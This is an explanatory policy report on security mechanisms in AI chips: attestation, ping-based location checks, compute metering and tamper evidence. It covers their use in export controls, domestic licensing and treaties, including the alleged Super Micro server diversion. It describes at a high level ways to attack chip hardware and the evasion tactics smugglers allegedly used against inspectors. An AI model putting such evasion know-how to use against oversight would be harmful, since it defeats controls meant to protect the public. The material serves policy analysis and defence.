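# Which hardware mechanisms on AI chips suit export controls, domestic licensing and international compute agreements

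## What can an AI chip report or refuse to do, and why would governments want it to?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are security features in AI chips, or in the equipment around them, that let an outside party check how someone uses the chips or limit that use. Similar features are common in other devices. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised apps. Most uses of these mechanisms to govern AI chips are still proposals. Supporters want the mechanisms for export controls, for domestic rules on very large AI training runs, and for agreements in which rival states limit their computing power.

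Governments look to hardware because it is harder to copy than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms can spread around the world as files, while chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. High-end data-centre AI chips were also less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect only a tiny share of chips.

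### Chips, clusters and counting computation

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models in data centres. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers until it does well on a large body of data. Most of that work is simple arithmetic that a machine can do in parallel, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that AI chips are far better at this than ordinary processors (CPUs). The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100, from its Hopper generation, and the newer Blackwell chips. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips.

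One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers join many into a cluster. Very fast links connect the chips within a server or rack, and a slower network connects the racks. The most common arrangement for Blackwell chips is a rack of 72, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI. During training, each chip handles a share of the data or a slice of the model and has to keep exchanging results with the others, so unconnected chips would be of little use. O’Gara and colleagues put the typical cluster for a frontier model at more than 100,000 H100s, usually on a single site, though developers want to train across several.

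Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert their capacity to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The method used by You et al. compares chips by their peak rate of operations on 8-bit numbers. By that measure, Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's capacity, so 1.5 of them make one H100-equivalent. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total capacity of AI chips sold by then at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

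That unit describes how fast a stock of chips can work, whereas developers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up a model's arithmetic. Dividing that total by the chips' speed gives the length of the run. AI 2027 gives the H100's score on the performance scale in US export rules as about 15,800. The scale multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, an H100 performs 15,800 ÷ 16 ≈ 990 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10¹⁵. Ten thousand H100s can therefore perform at most 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

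Real clusters run well below their peak speed. If the chips averaged 40% of peak, which is not unusual, the run would take about 290 days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A small cluster can perform as many operations as a large one by running longer, so the number of chips alone doesn't show the size of a training run. Speed also depends on the number format, since an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

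### How a chip proves what it is

A chip's evidence about itself depends on digital signatures. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a message came from the holder of the private key and has not been altered since, but cannot use it to forge a signature.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how the H100 uses such keys. Nvidia leaves much of the system undocumented, so they combined patents and open driver code with their own experiments. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses in the silicon. Nobody can change that key afterwards, and only one small security processor inside the chip can read it. A certificate confirms that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. A chain of further certificates authenticates that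 one, ending at Nvidia's self-signed root certificate.

Each time the chip starts, it first runs code that nobody can modify. In a process called secure boot, it then loads its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, piece by piece and checks Nvidia's signature on each piece before running it. The chip also computes hashes of the firmware, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the software even slightly. It combines its factory secret with some of these hashes to produce a second private key, the attestation key, so changing the firmware behind those hashes would change the key. The chip uses its factory key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

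A verifier can ask the chip for an attestation report. On the H100, the report contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a component or setting, and the chip signs the report with its attestation key. The verifier first follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, using a separately obtained copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the one on the machine. It also checks an online Nvidia service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. If the certificates and the report's signature are valid, the verifier compares the fingerprints in the report with Nvidia's list of those that approved firmware should produce. A single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

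A pass shows only that this is a particular, genuine Nvidia chip running known firmware with known settings. It doesn't show where the chip is, who bought it or what it was calculating last week. To cover such things, designers would have to add a trusted component that measures them, such as a counter, and have the chip sign the result. Much of the process also depends on Nvidia, which installs the key, signs the root certificate, keeps the list of revocations and supplies the values for comparison.

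### What already ships, and whom it protects

Everything in that sequence is on the market. Nvidia has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the V100 in 2017, and the H100 added confidential computing, which runs code in a protected part of the machine that the owner cannot read.

Companies that rent computers in the cloud use this to hide their models and data from the cloud provider. A renter's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated section of the host computer whose memory the CPU encrypts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the protection extends to the GPU. The CPU attests to the software in the virtual machine, the GPU attests to its own state, and the GPU releases the session keys only after both attestations pass verification. From the two attestations, the renter learns what software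 was loaded and which chip it runs on.

Newer chips extend this protection. According to NVIDIA's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), eight Hopper GPUs can share one confidential virtual machine, but the data passing between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that data too, again for up to eight GPUs.

The H100 also has counters that track its operations, memory use and power draw. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia designed them for debugging and did not consider that an owner might want to falsify them. They are off in full confidential mode because Nertney and Mandakolathur regard them as a way to infer what a customer is doing, which a regulator might want to know.

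These features guard against the operator of the host computer, who might load doctored firmware or tap the wires between CPU and GPU. Nvidia's white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Cloud customers can probably accept that gap, since most of them would leave a provider caught taking its own chips apart to steal from them.

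A government would be using the same features against the chip's owner. The owner has the hardware in a private building for years and may be willing to ruin some chips to learn how to defeat the features on the rest. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) acknowledges that commercial versions of these features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

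### Four kinds of fact

A verifier might first want to know where a chip is. A server at a known location can send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

A chip cannot detect a change of ownership, so tracking who holds it requires a chip registry, which records each chip under a unique identifier from fabrication to destruction. Ansari compares this to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of fissile material. Every sale would add an entry, and an owner could use the chip's factory key to show that it matches its record. CNAS considers some way of tracking ownership necessary to support any on-chip mechanism.

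A chip could also show how much it has computed. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which a meter in the chip counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and a secure module signs the reading. To calculate the size of a training run from these readings, the verifier has to know which chips took part. Otherwise a developer could submit accurate readings from half the cluster and omit the rest.

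The remaining fact is what the chip computed, which can be checked in more or less detail. A coarse check is meant only to distinguish AI training from other work, using signs such as the number of chips involved, steady use near peak performance and the pattern of traffic between chips. A more detailed check would establish whether a developer trained on a forbidden dataset or ran a required safety test. Confidential computing might let the developer prove this without handing over the data or the model.

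Some of this evidence can come from outside the chip. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing, and a data centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of how hard its machines are working. Ansari cites BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A climate simulation can draw power in much the same way, so meter readings alone can't show whether the machines are running AI.

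Features that establish any of these facts only provide evidence, which somebody must then act on. Other features impose a limit directly, for example by stopping a chip from working when its licence runs out.

### Three objectives

Each of the three objectives has a prover, who must show compliance, and a verifier, who must be convinced. The parties in these roles differ a good deal between objectives.

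The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, under export controls administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip after export, according to CNAS. The prover here is the exporter or the foreign buyer, who would have to show that the chips are still where the authorisation allows. The likely cheater is a buyer or reseller, perhaps behind a front company, who passes the chips on to a barred user, a practice known as diversion. The verifier is BIS, probably with the chip maker's help. Congress is considering making location verification compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes as one of three chip-security bills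 that senators may attach to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a slate of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China.

Domestic rules apply to companies within a government's own reach, and usually give developers extra duties once their training compute passes a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess that risk and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. A government could also require a licence before a training run begins. Ansari finds that the existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves.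 The developer is the prover, sometimes along with the cloud company whose chips it rents. The developer is also the likely cheater, since it could understate a run or split one between several providers so that none of them sees the whole run. The verifier is a national regulator, which can demand records, question staff and impose fines.

The parties to an international compute agreement would be states. Two rivals might, for instance, promise not to train any model above a certain size. No such agreement is in force, and Ansari places the proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. The prover would be a state, answering for its companies as well as its own laboratories. That state would also be the likely cheater, and it could use its engineers, its intelligence services and possibly its own chip industry to cheat. The verifier would be the other state or a joint inspectorate.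 Each side would be both prover and verifier, and neither could search the other's offices or fine it. Some researchers propose putting a sealed processor called FlexHEG beside each AI chip to enforce rules both sides have agreed on. The evidence from any device has to convince a rival, and officials in Beijing have little reason to accept a chain of certificates that ends at a company in California.

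## What determines how strong a mechanism has to be?

Whether a mechanism is secure enough depends on its purpose, since a seal that would deter a cloud company might not deter a state. The answers to six questions determine how strong the mechanism has to be for a given objective: what claim the evidence has to prove, who holds the chip, what that party can do to it, whether that party minds being caught, how large a violation has to be before it matters, and who has to believe the result.

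Suppose a cloud company outside the United States has bought 5,000 chips under an export authorisation. The mechanism has to show that the chips are still in the company's data centre, regardless of what they are computing. The company can open its own servers, but it probably has no laboratory for altering silicon. It would want to avoid being caught, because it could lose access to more chips. A barred buyer would gain little from a handful of missing chips but might benefit from a few thousand. The evidence has to satisfy BIS, which has reason to trust an American chip maker's signatures.

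Nearly every answer changes if two rival states agree to cap the size of training runs. Each state then has to prove what its chips have computed, which is harder than proving where they are. The state holding the chips has specialist laboratories that could help it tamper with them, and its rival may not trust the chip maker's signatures.

### Who is attacking the chip

In security work, the adversary is anyone who tries to get around a mechanism. CNAS points out that this could be a company that is not otherwise an enemy but is trying to evade a regulation.

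CNAS sorts adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery, and O'Gara and colleagues have adopted its definitions. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are "very averse to being discovered". In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very heavily and are "indifferent" to being discovered.

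Ansari sorts adversaries into tiers by who they are and what equipment they have. The lowest tier is commercial firms avoiding licensing costs or reporting rules, which would mostly attack the software. They might load altered firmware where secure boot is weak, or rearrange a training run so that it looks like other work. The next tier is well-resourced non-state groups, which could buy tools that infer a secret key from tiny changes in a chip's power use, or that disturb its voltage just as it checks a licence. The top tier is states, which have laboratories that can strip a chip down and rewire its circuits with a focused ion beam.

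The two schemes treat states differently. CNAS classes a government as a covert adversary while it pretends to honour a treaty and as an open adversary once it withdraws. Ansari puts all states in a single tier and requires only that tampering by states leave evidence, which won't deter a government that has stopped hiding its violations.

In *Part II* of a report series on FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne (2025) base their threat models on whether chips only verify compliance with a treaty or also enforce it. For verification, they assume a state would cheat covertly, since a state willing to break the treaty openly would have no need to deceive anyone. If the chips must also enforce the treaty, they have to resist tampering even after the state has renounced it and assigned thousands of experts to defeat them.

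Fear of whistleblowers also limits how many people a company can involve in cheating on domestic rules. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to rely on a few trusted employees, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state could keep hundreds of specialists on a secret operation. If the state had helped design the mechanism, it could also have planted a weakness years earlier.

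### One chip or ten thousand

The number of chips an attacker has to compromise depends on the aim. Petrie and Aarne note that one compromised device might be enough to steal a model, while an attacker trying to get round a licensing rule might have to modify thousands or even millions.

Physical attacks get expensive at that scale. If a specialist team needed a day to rewire one chip, rewiring ten thousand would take one team 27 years, or a hundred teams 100 days, not counting the chips they ruin. Ansari considers chip-by-chip campaigns economically implausible even for a state, but doesn't estimate the time or cost per chip. Giving each chip its own secret key, as in the H100, also helps, because an attacker who extracts one key can't use it to impersonate other chips.

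Software attacks spread much more easily than physical ones, since an attacker who finds a flaw in the firmware can exploit it on every chip that runs the same version. Petrie and Aarne therefore want FlexHEG to withstand any attack that doesn't involve opening the device. For attacks that do, they settle for an enclosure that records the intrusion or disables the chip.

A backdoor added during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run, and Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than tampering with individual chips. Physical attacks may also become easier, as O'Gara and colleagues report that the electron microscopes and ion-beam machines attackers would need are getting cheaper.

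### Why traces of tampering can be enough

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat it. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector quickly and cheaply see that an attack has happened, but doesn't prevent it.

Tamper evidence may be enough to deter an adversary that fears discovery. CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips could be sufficiently secure wherever occasional physical inspections are possible, and that full tamper-proofing would reduce the number of inspections needed. Ansari also recommends tamper evidence, comparing it to the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for violations but cannot physically prevent them. Tamper-evident hardware is simpler, but the owner has to let inspectors into the building.

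Tamper evidence works less well for commitments about future use, because an inspector who finds broken seals after a treaty has collapsed can't stop the owner from using the chips. For these commitments, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to detect an intrusion and permanently disable the chip before the attacker gets through.

Seals may not be enough even against a covert state. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, Cankaya considers full protection against a highly capable adversary unlikely in the near future, especially when the verifier doesn't know all of the adversary's methods. The design therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or even guards watch the equipment while it is in use.

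### When cheating stops paying

Cryptographers have a precise definition of an adversary that cheats only if it can avoid being caught. Researchers had traditionally assumed either that parties follow the rules, while perhaps trying to learn more than they should, or that they will do anything. Protecting against parties who will do anything takes a lot of computation. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed this adversary as a middle case, which they thought was common in business and diplomacy.

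Some cryptographic protocols allow some cheating to succeed but guarantee that the honest side will detect an attempt with at least a chosen probability, called the deterrence factor. In one protocol, a party prepares several encrypted copies of a computation, and the other party opens all but one to check them. Someone who doctors one copy out of ten gets away with it only if that copy stays closed, so the check catches the change about nine times in ten.

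Cankaya applies the model to compute agreements and gives this condition for deterrence:

**probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating**

To deter a violation, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than 20 times the gain if the chance is 5%.

The condition assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. In Aumann and Lindell's strictest version, a cheater who is caught gets nothing; they compare letting the cheater keep the gain to letting a bank robber keep the money. With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty larger than the gain is then enough to deter cheating. A check that exposes a forbidden training run halfway through should therefore deter better than one that exposes it after the developer has the finished model.

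Engineers can make cheating more likely to be detected, but the penalty depends on what a regulator, a chip supplier or a rival state would do. A government that expected cheating to give it a decisive military lead might accept almost any penalty.

A failed check might also have an innocent cause, such as a software error or a cosmic ray. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if cheaters can pass off failed checks as malfunctions, and that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks.

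The verifier may also need to convince others. *Calling Out Cheaters* explains that in the basic covert model, a party that detects cheating cannot prove it to an outsider such as a judge. The paper extends the model so that the party also receives a certificate it can publish, which nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Similar evidence could make getting caught breaking a treaty more damaging for a state, because other governments wouldn't have to take the accuser's word.

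### What random checks can catch

Random sampling is a cheap way to raise the probability of detection. Suppose a fraction f of the chips are in violation. A randomly chosen chip is compliant with probability 1 − f, so n independently chosen chips are all compliant with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one violation is therefore:

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 1% of chips are in violation, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% are, the chance falls to about 26%, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. How sure the verifier has to be is partly a political question, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, lists it among the political trade-offs of verification.

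The number of checks needed to detect a given number of diverted chips depends on the total number of chips, even though that total doesn't appear in the formula. A thousand diverted chips are 1% of a stock of 100,000 but 0.1% of a stock of a million, so the larger stock needs ten times as many checks.

The calculation holds only if the selection is random and the owner can't predict it or swap chips before the inspector arrives. The list must also include the violating chips, because even checking every declared chip won't find an undeclared cluster. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a cheating developer could report a few tampered chips as lost, so the verifier can't just drop missing chips from the sample.

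Each check must also be reliable. If 1% of chips are in violation and an inspector recognises only half of those, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one. False alarms also add up. If one check in a thousand wrongly flags a compliant chip, an honest owner has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development (R&D) or speculative.

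Some mechanisms have more than one rating, partly because readiness depends on the adversary. For example, software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Ansari rates it deployable now where users cooperate and near-term where they try to evade detection.

Ansari also judges how well each mechanism suits four settings:

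| Setting | Mechanisms that fit best | Ansari's readiness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud companies' records, customer identity checks, workload classification, confidential-computing attestation, licences for large training runs | Mostly deployable now or near-term; attestation strong enough for a regulator requires R&D |
| Bilateral agreement | Location tracking, remote attestation, remote disablement, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment | Export and equipment controls deployable now; software-based location tracking near-term; remote disablement requires R&D |
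| Multilateral treaty | On-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches, physical inspection, supply-chain controls | The first four require R&D; inspection and some supply-chain controls deployable now |
| Industry self-regulation | Cloud companies' records, access controls, confidential-computing attestation, internal licensing | Records and access controls deployable now; attestation as for domestic regulation |

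Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature. Proof of training, for instance, would let a verifier replay parts of a run from saved snapshots of the model, but researchers have not yet developed a version that is both provably secure and efficient. Most of the technology that still needs development sits on or beside the chip, whereas inspectors could visit data centres now and governments already restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

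The four settings don't match the three objectives exactly. Ansari discusses US export controls under the bilateral agreement setting, although the US imposes them without the other country's consent. A reseller hiding chips from BIS is also a much weaker adversary than a state cheating on a treaty.

The ratings are one person's assessment of the published literature. Ansari did not formally consult experts and acknowledges that secret work by chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. In the domestic ratings, Ansari describes all five best-fitting mechanisms as deployable now or in the near term, which conflicts with a rating elsewhere that confidential-computing attestation for governance requires R&D.

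## How do export-controlled chips reach barred users?

Chips usually reach barred users through sales that look ordinary. A company in a permitted country buys servers, then either ships them to a barred user or keeps them and rents them to one.

### What the rules restrict

US export controls cover the most powerful AI chips, the servers that contain them and related software. The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send these chips to three of the country groups defined by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), one of which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Exporters don't need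 a licence for a buyer in those five countries if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, but they must report the sale.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set conditions for approving some chip sales to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer also had to screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties couldn't use the chips remotely.

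Until November, the controls applied to the hardware and mostly did not restrict who used it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its export regulations did not cover cloud computing. Under that interpretation, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import.

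The new rule requires a licence if the exporter knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million points on the performance scale in US export rules, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above this level have 90 days to get a licence.

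### Where the exporter loses sight of a chip

An AI chip can pass through several companies before it reaches its user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the main sales channels. Nvidia sells some of its AI chips directly to the companies that will use them. Other customers buy from server builders, such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, or through distributors. The few large distributors rarely deal with end users and usually sell through resellers, many of them small firms around the world.

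Each company knows its own customer but may know little about who buys the chip next, and the law doesn't always require it to find out. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. But they must investigate warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and they can't deliberately avoid learning inconvenient facts.

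A foreign reseller is still bound by US export law, but enforcing the law against one is harder. BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own authority, while a criminal case needs an indictment and usually an extradition. To trace a chip through a series of foreign owners, investigators need company records and perhaps access to buildings abroad. Getting these may be impractical without the foreign government's help.

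### Routes and amounts

Some restricted chips reach China by transshipment, in which a seller sends goods through a third country to hide where they are going. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to use Thailand in the same way.

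Some buyers in China seek restricted chips fairly openly. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the proper credentials.

A company's ownership can also hide the real buyer. A company registered in Singapore might belong to a Chinese parent, or to people acting for one, and still keep its chips where it said it would. C4ADS examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and concluded that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. In November, House Democrats asked for records of a US investigation into possible diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Much or all of the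 hardware Megaspeed imported may still be where it is supposed to be.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, calls diversion "indisputable" but its exact volume unknown. C4ADS found shipments and university purchases totalling about $15 million, but it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention and says its figures almost certainly understate the problem. In a single criminal case, US prosecutors allege that smugglers moved more than 30 times as much in about three weeks.

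### The Super Micro case

That case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a California company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment.

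Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's summary gives an amount diverted only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers went to China, though news reports often describe the full $2.5 billion as diverted.

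The university purchases that C4ADS found cost about $30,000 per chip. At that price, $510 million would pay for about 17,000 chips. This estimate is very rough because prices differ between models and servers contain other expensive parts, but it is well above the few thousand chips that might make a difference to a barred buyer.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), they put shipments on hold and began audits, but Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

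The conspirators allegedly filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas because the real servers were already in China. One auditor never visited the warehouses, and Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* reports the indictment's claim that Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas while the auditor enjoyed entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

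The US Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors say that before the inspection, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then put them on the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

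### Which evidence smugglers can fake

If the indictment is right, the conspirators faked nearly everything the auditors and inspectors relied on, including purchase records, leases, serial numbers, the servers' appearance and the identity of someone present. Checking a larger sample would not have helped, because an inspector who only read stickers could have checked the whole warehouse without noticing that any servers were missing.

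The replicas could not compute. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and compare visitors' credentials with a list submitted in advance. They also suggest using serial numbers only for a first screening, then powering up a chip and having it produce a signed attestation. A replica has no factory key, so it can't produce a valid signature.

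Testing chips takes longer than reading a label, especially if the servers are still in boxes, and it shows only that the tested chips are genuine. A smuggler could keep a few real servers at the front of the warehouse, so the inspector has to choose which ones to test and compare their identities with the export records.

The building can also provide evidence. Thousands of AI servers need a lot of space, power and cooling, which a company can't fake with a false lease. Avellar and Grunewald point out that even an inspector without a list of serial numbers could become suspicious if the site couldn't hold the chips a company had bought.

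### Checking the place, the customer and the use

Avellar and Grunewald divide checks on exported chips into three types. End-location checks test whether the chips are still in an authorised place, for instance through visits by inspectors or by having the chips respond to timed signals from a nearby server. End-user checks are meant to identify the company buying or using the chips and who owns it. End-use checks test whether anyone is using the computing power for a forbidden purpose.

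These checks catch different kinds of diversion:

| Route | End-location check | End-user check | End-use check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front company buys servers and ships them to China | Can catch it after delivery, if inspectors test the hardware | Can catch it before the sale, if records reveal the real customer | May flag an order too large for the company's business |
| A reseller sends chips on through a third country | Can catch it once the chips are due at a data centre | Misses it if the seller checks only the first buyer | Misses it if the seller checks only the first buyer |
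| A company with hidden Chinese owners keeps the chips where it said it would | Misses it | Can catch it, if ownership records are accurate | May flag a business with no obvious need for the chips |
| A barred company rents chips in a permitted country | Misses it | Can catch it, if the cloud provider checks who owns its customers | Can catch it, if auditors count the computing power each customer gets |

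Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and timed signals as highly effective, checks on customers as moderately effective, and comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as weak. These ratings are their judgement and not based on tests. The "high" rating for inspections looks generous after the Super Micro case, unless inspectors do more than check serial numbers.

Background checks on customers happen before the sale, when the exporter can still refuse. But they depend on company records, which may be outdated or incomplete in some countries, and a determined buyer can add more layers of ownership. Company-1 was a harder case because insiders at the seller were allegedly helping the customer pass the checks.

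Detecting remote use requires different evidence. When Avellar and Grunewald finished their paper, US export rules did not directly cover cloud access, so they discussed audits of cloud companies mainly as preparation for a future rule. The November rule has made those audits much more relevant. An auditor would compare a cloud company's billing records with its logs of which customers used which chips, and check who ultimately owns the large customers.

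A barred company might avoid attention by renting a few hundred chips from each of several providers. The rule combines capacity across data centres that are networked to work as a unit, but separate providers might each stay below the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Splitting the chips this way would make them less useful for a single large training run, but it would matter less for running finished models, where many jobs can proceed separately.

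### Who the smugglers are

Avellar and Grunewald consider opponents ranging from brokers who specialise in forbidden sales, through firms that buy through shell companies, to well-funded, state-linked organisations. The defendants in the Super Micro case seem to have been motivated by money. They allegedly spent heavily on concealment, which fits what CNAS calls a covertly adversarial context. Unlike ordinary resellers, they also had help from people senior enough to interfere with the seller's own controls.

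Intermediaries have good reason to fear being caught. The most serious charge in the case carries up to 20 years in prison, and a broker who loses access to suppliers cannot stay in business. The final buyer in China has less to fear from US law. C4ADS found the university purchases in Chinese government records, which suggests that those buyers did not expect trouble from their own authorities. They do lose some manufacturer support, since Nvidia told Fortune that it provides no service for diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). Detection is therefore most likely to deter intermediaries, and it works best before the chips reach China.

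The Justice Department doesn't mention any tampering with the chips themselves in its account. Smugglers had little need to tamper with them while inspectors were checking labels and paperwork. If chips were required to have location verification, smugglers would have a reason to attack that feature, and they would have the hardware in their own warehouse and enough money to hire engineers.

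## How well can a chip's location be verified after export?

Ping-based location verification, the leading proposal for checking where exported chips are, uses the time a signal takes to reach a chip and come back. Current versions build on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Brass and Aarne wanted a method that would be hard to fake and probably wouldn't need new hardware.

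Satellite positioning is far more precise, usually to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre. IAPS notes that anyone can fake them for about $200. Locating a chip from nearby phone masts or wifi routers would typically require adding an antenna and trusting insecure networks.

### How timing limits distance

The verifier needs landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, and the verifier then checks the signature using the chip's public key.

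The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance or replay an old one. A decoy machine near the landmark can't sign the number because it doesn't have the key. The decoy could forward the number to the real chip somewhere else, but the extra distance would lengthen the delay.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

**maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2**

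If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 4 × 300 ÷ 2 = 600 km from the landmark.

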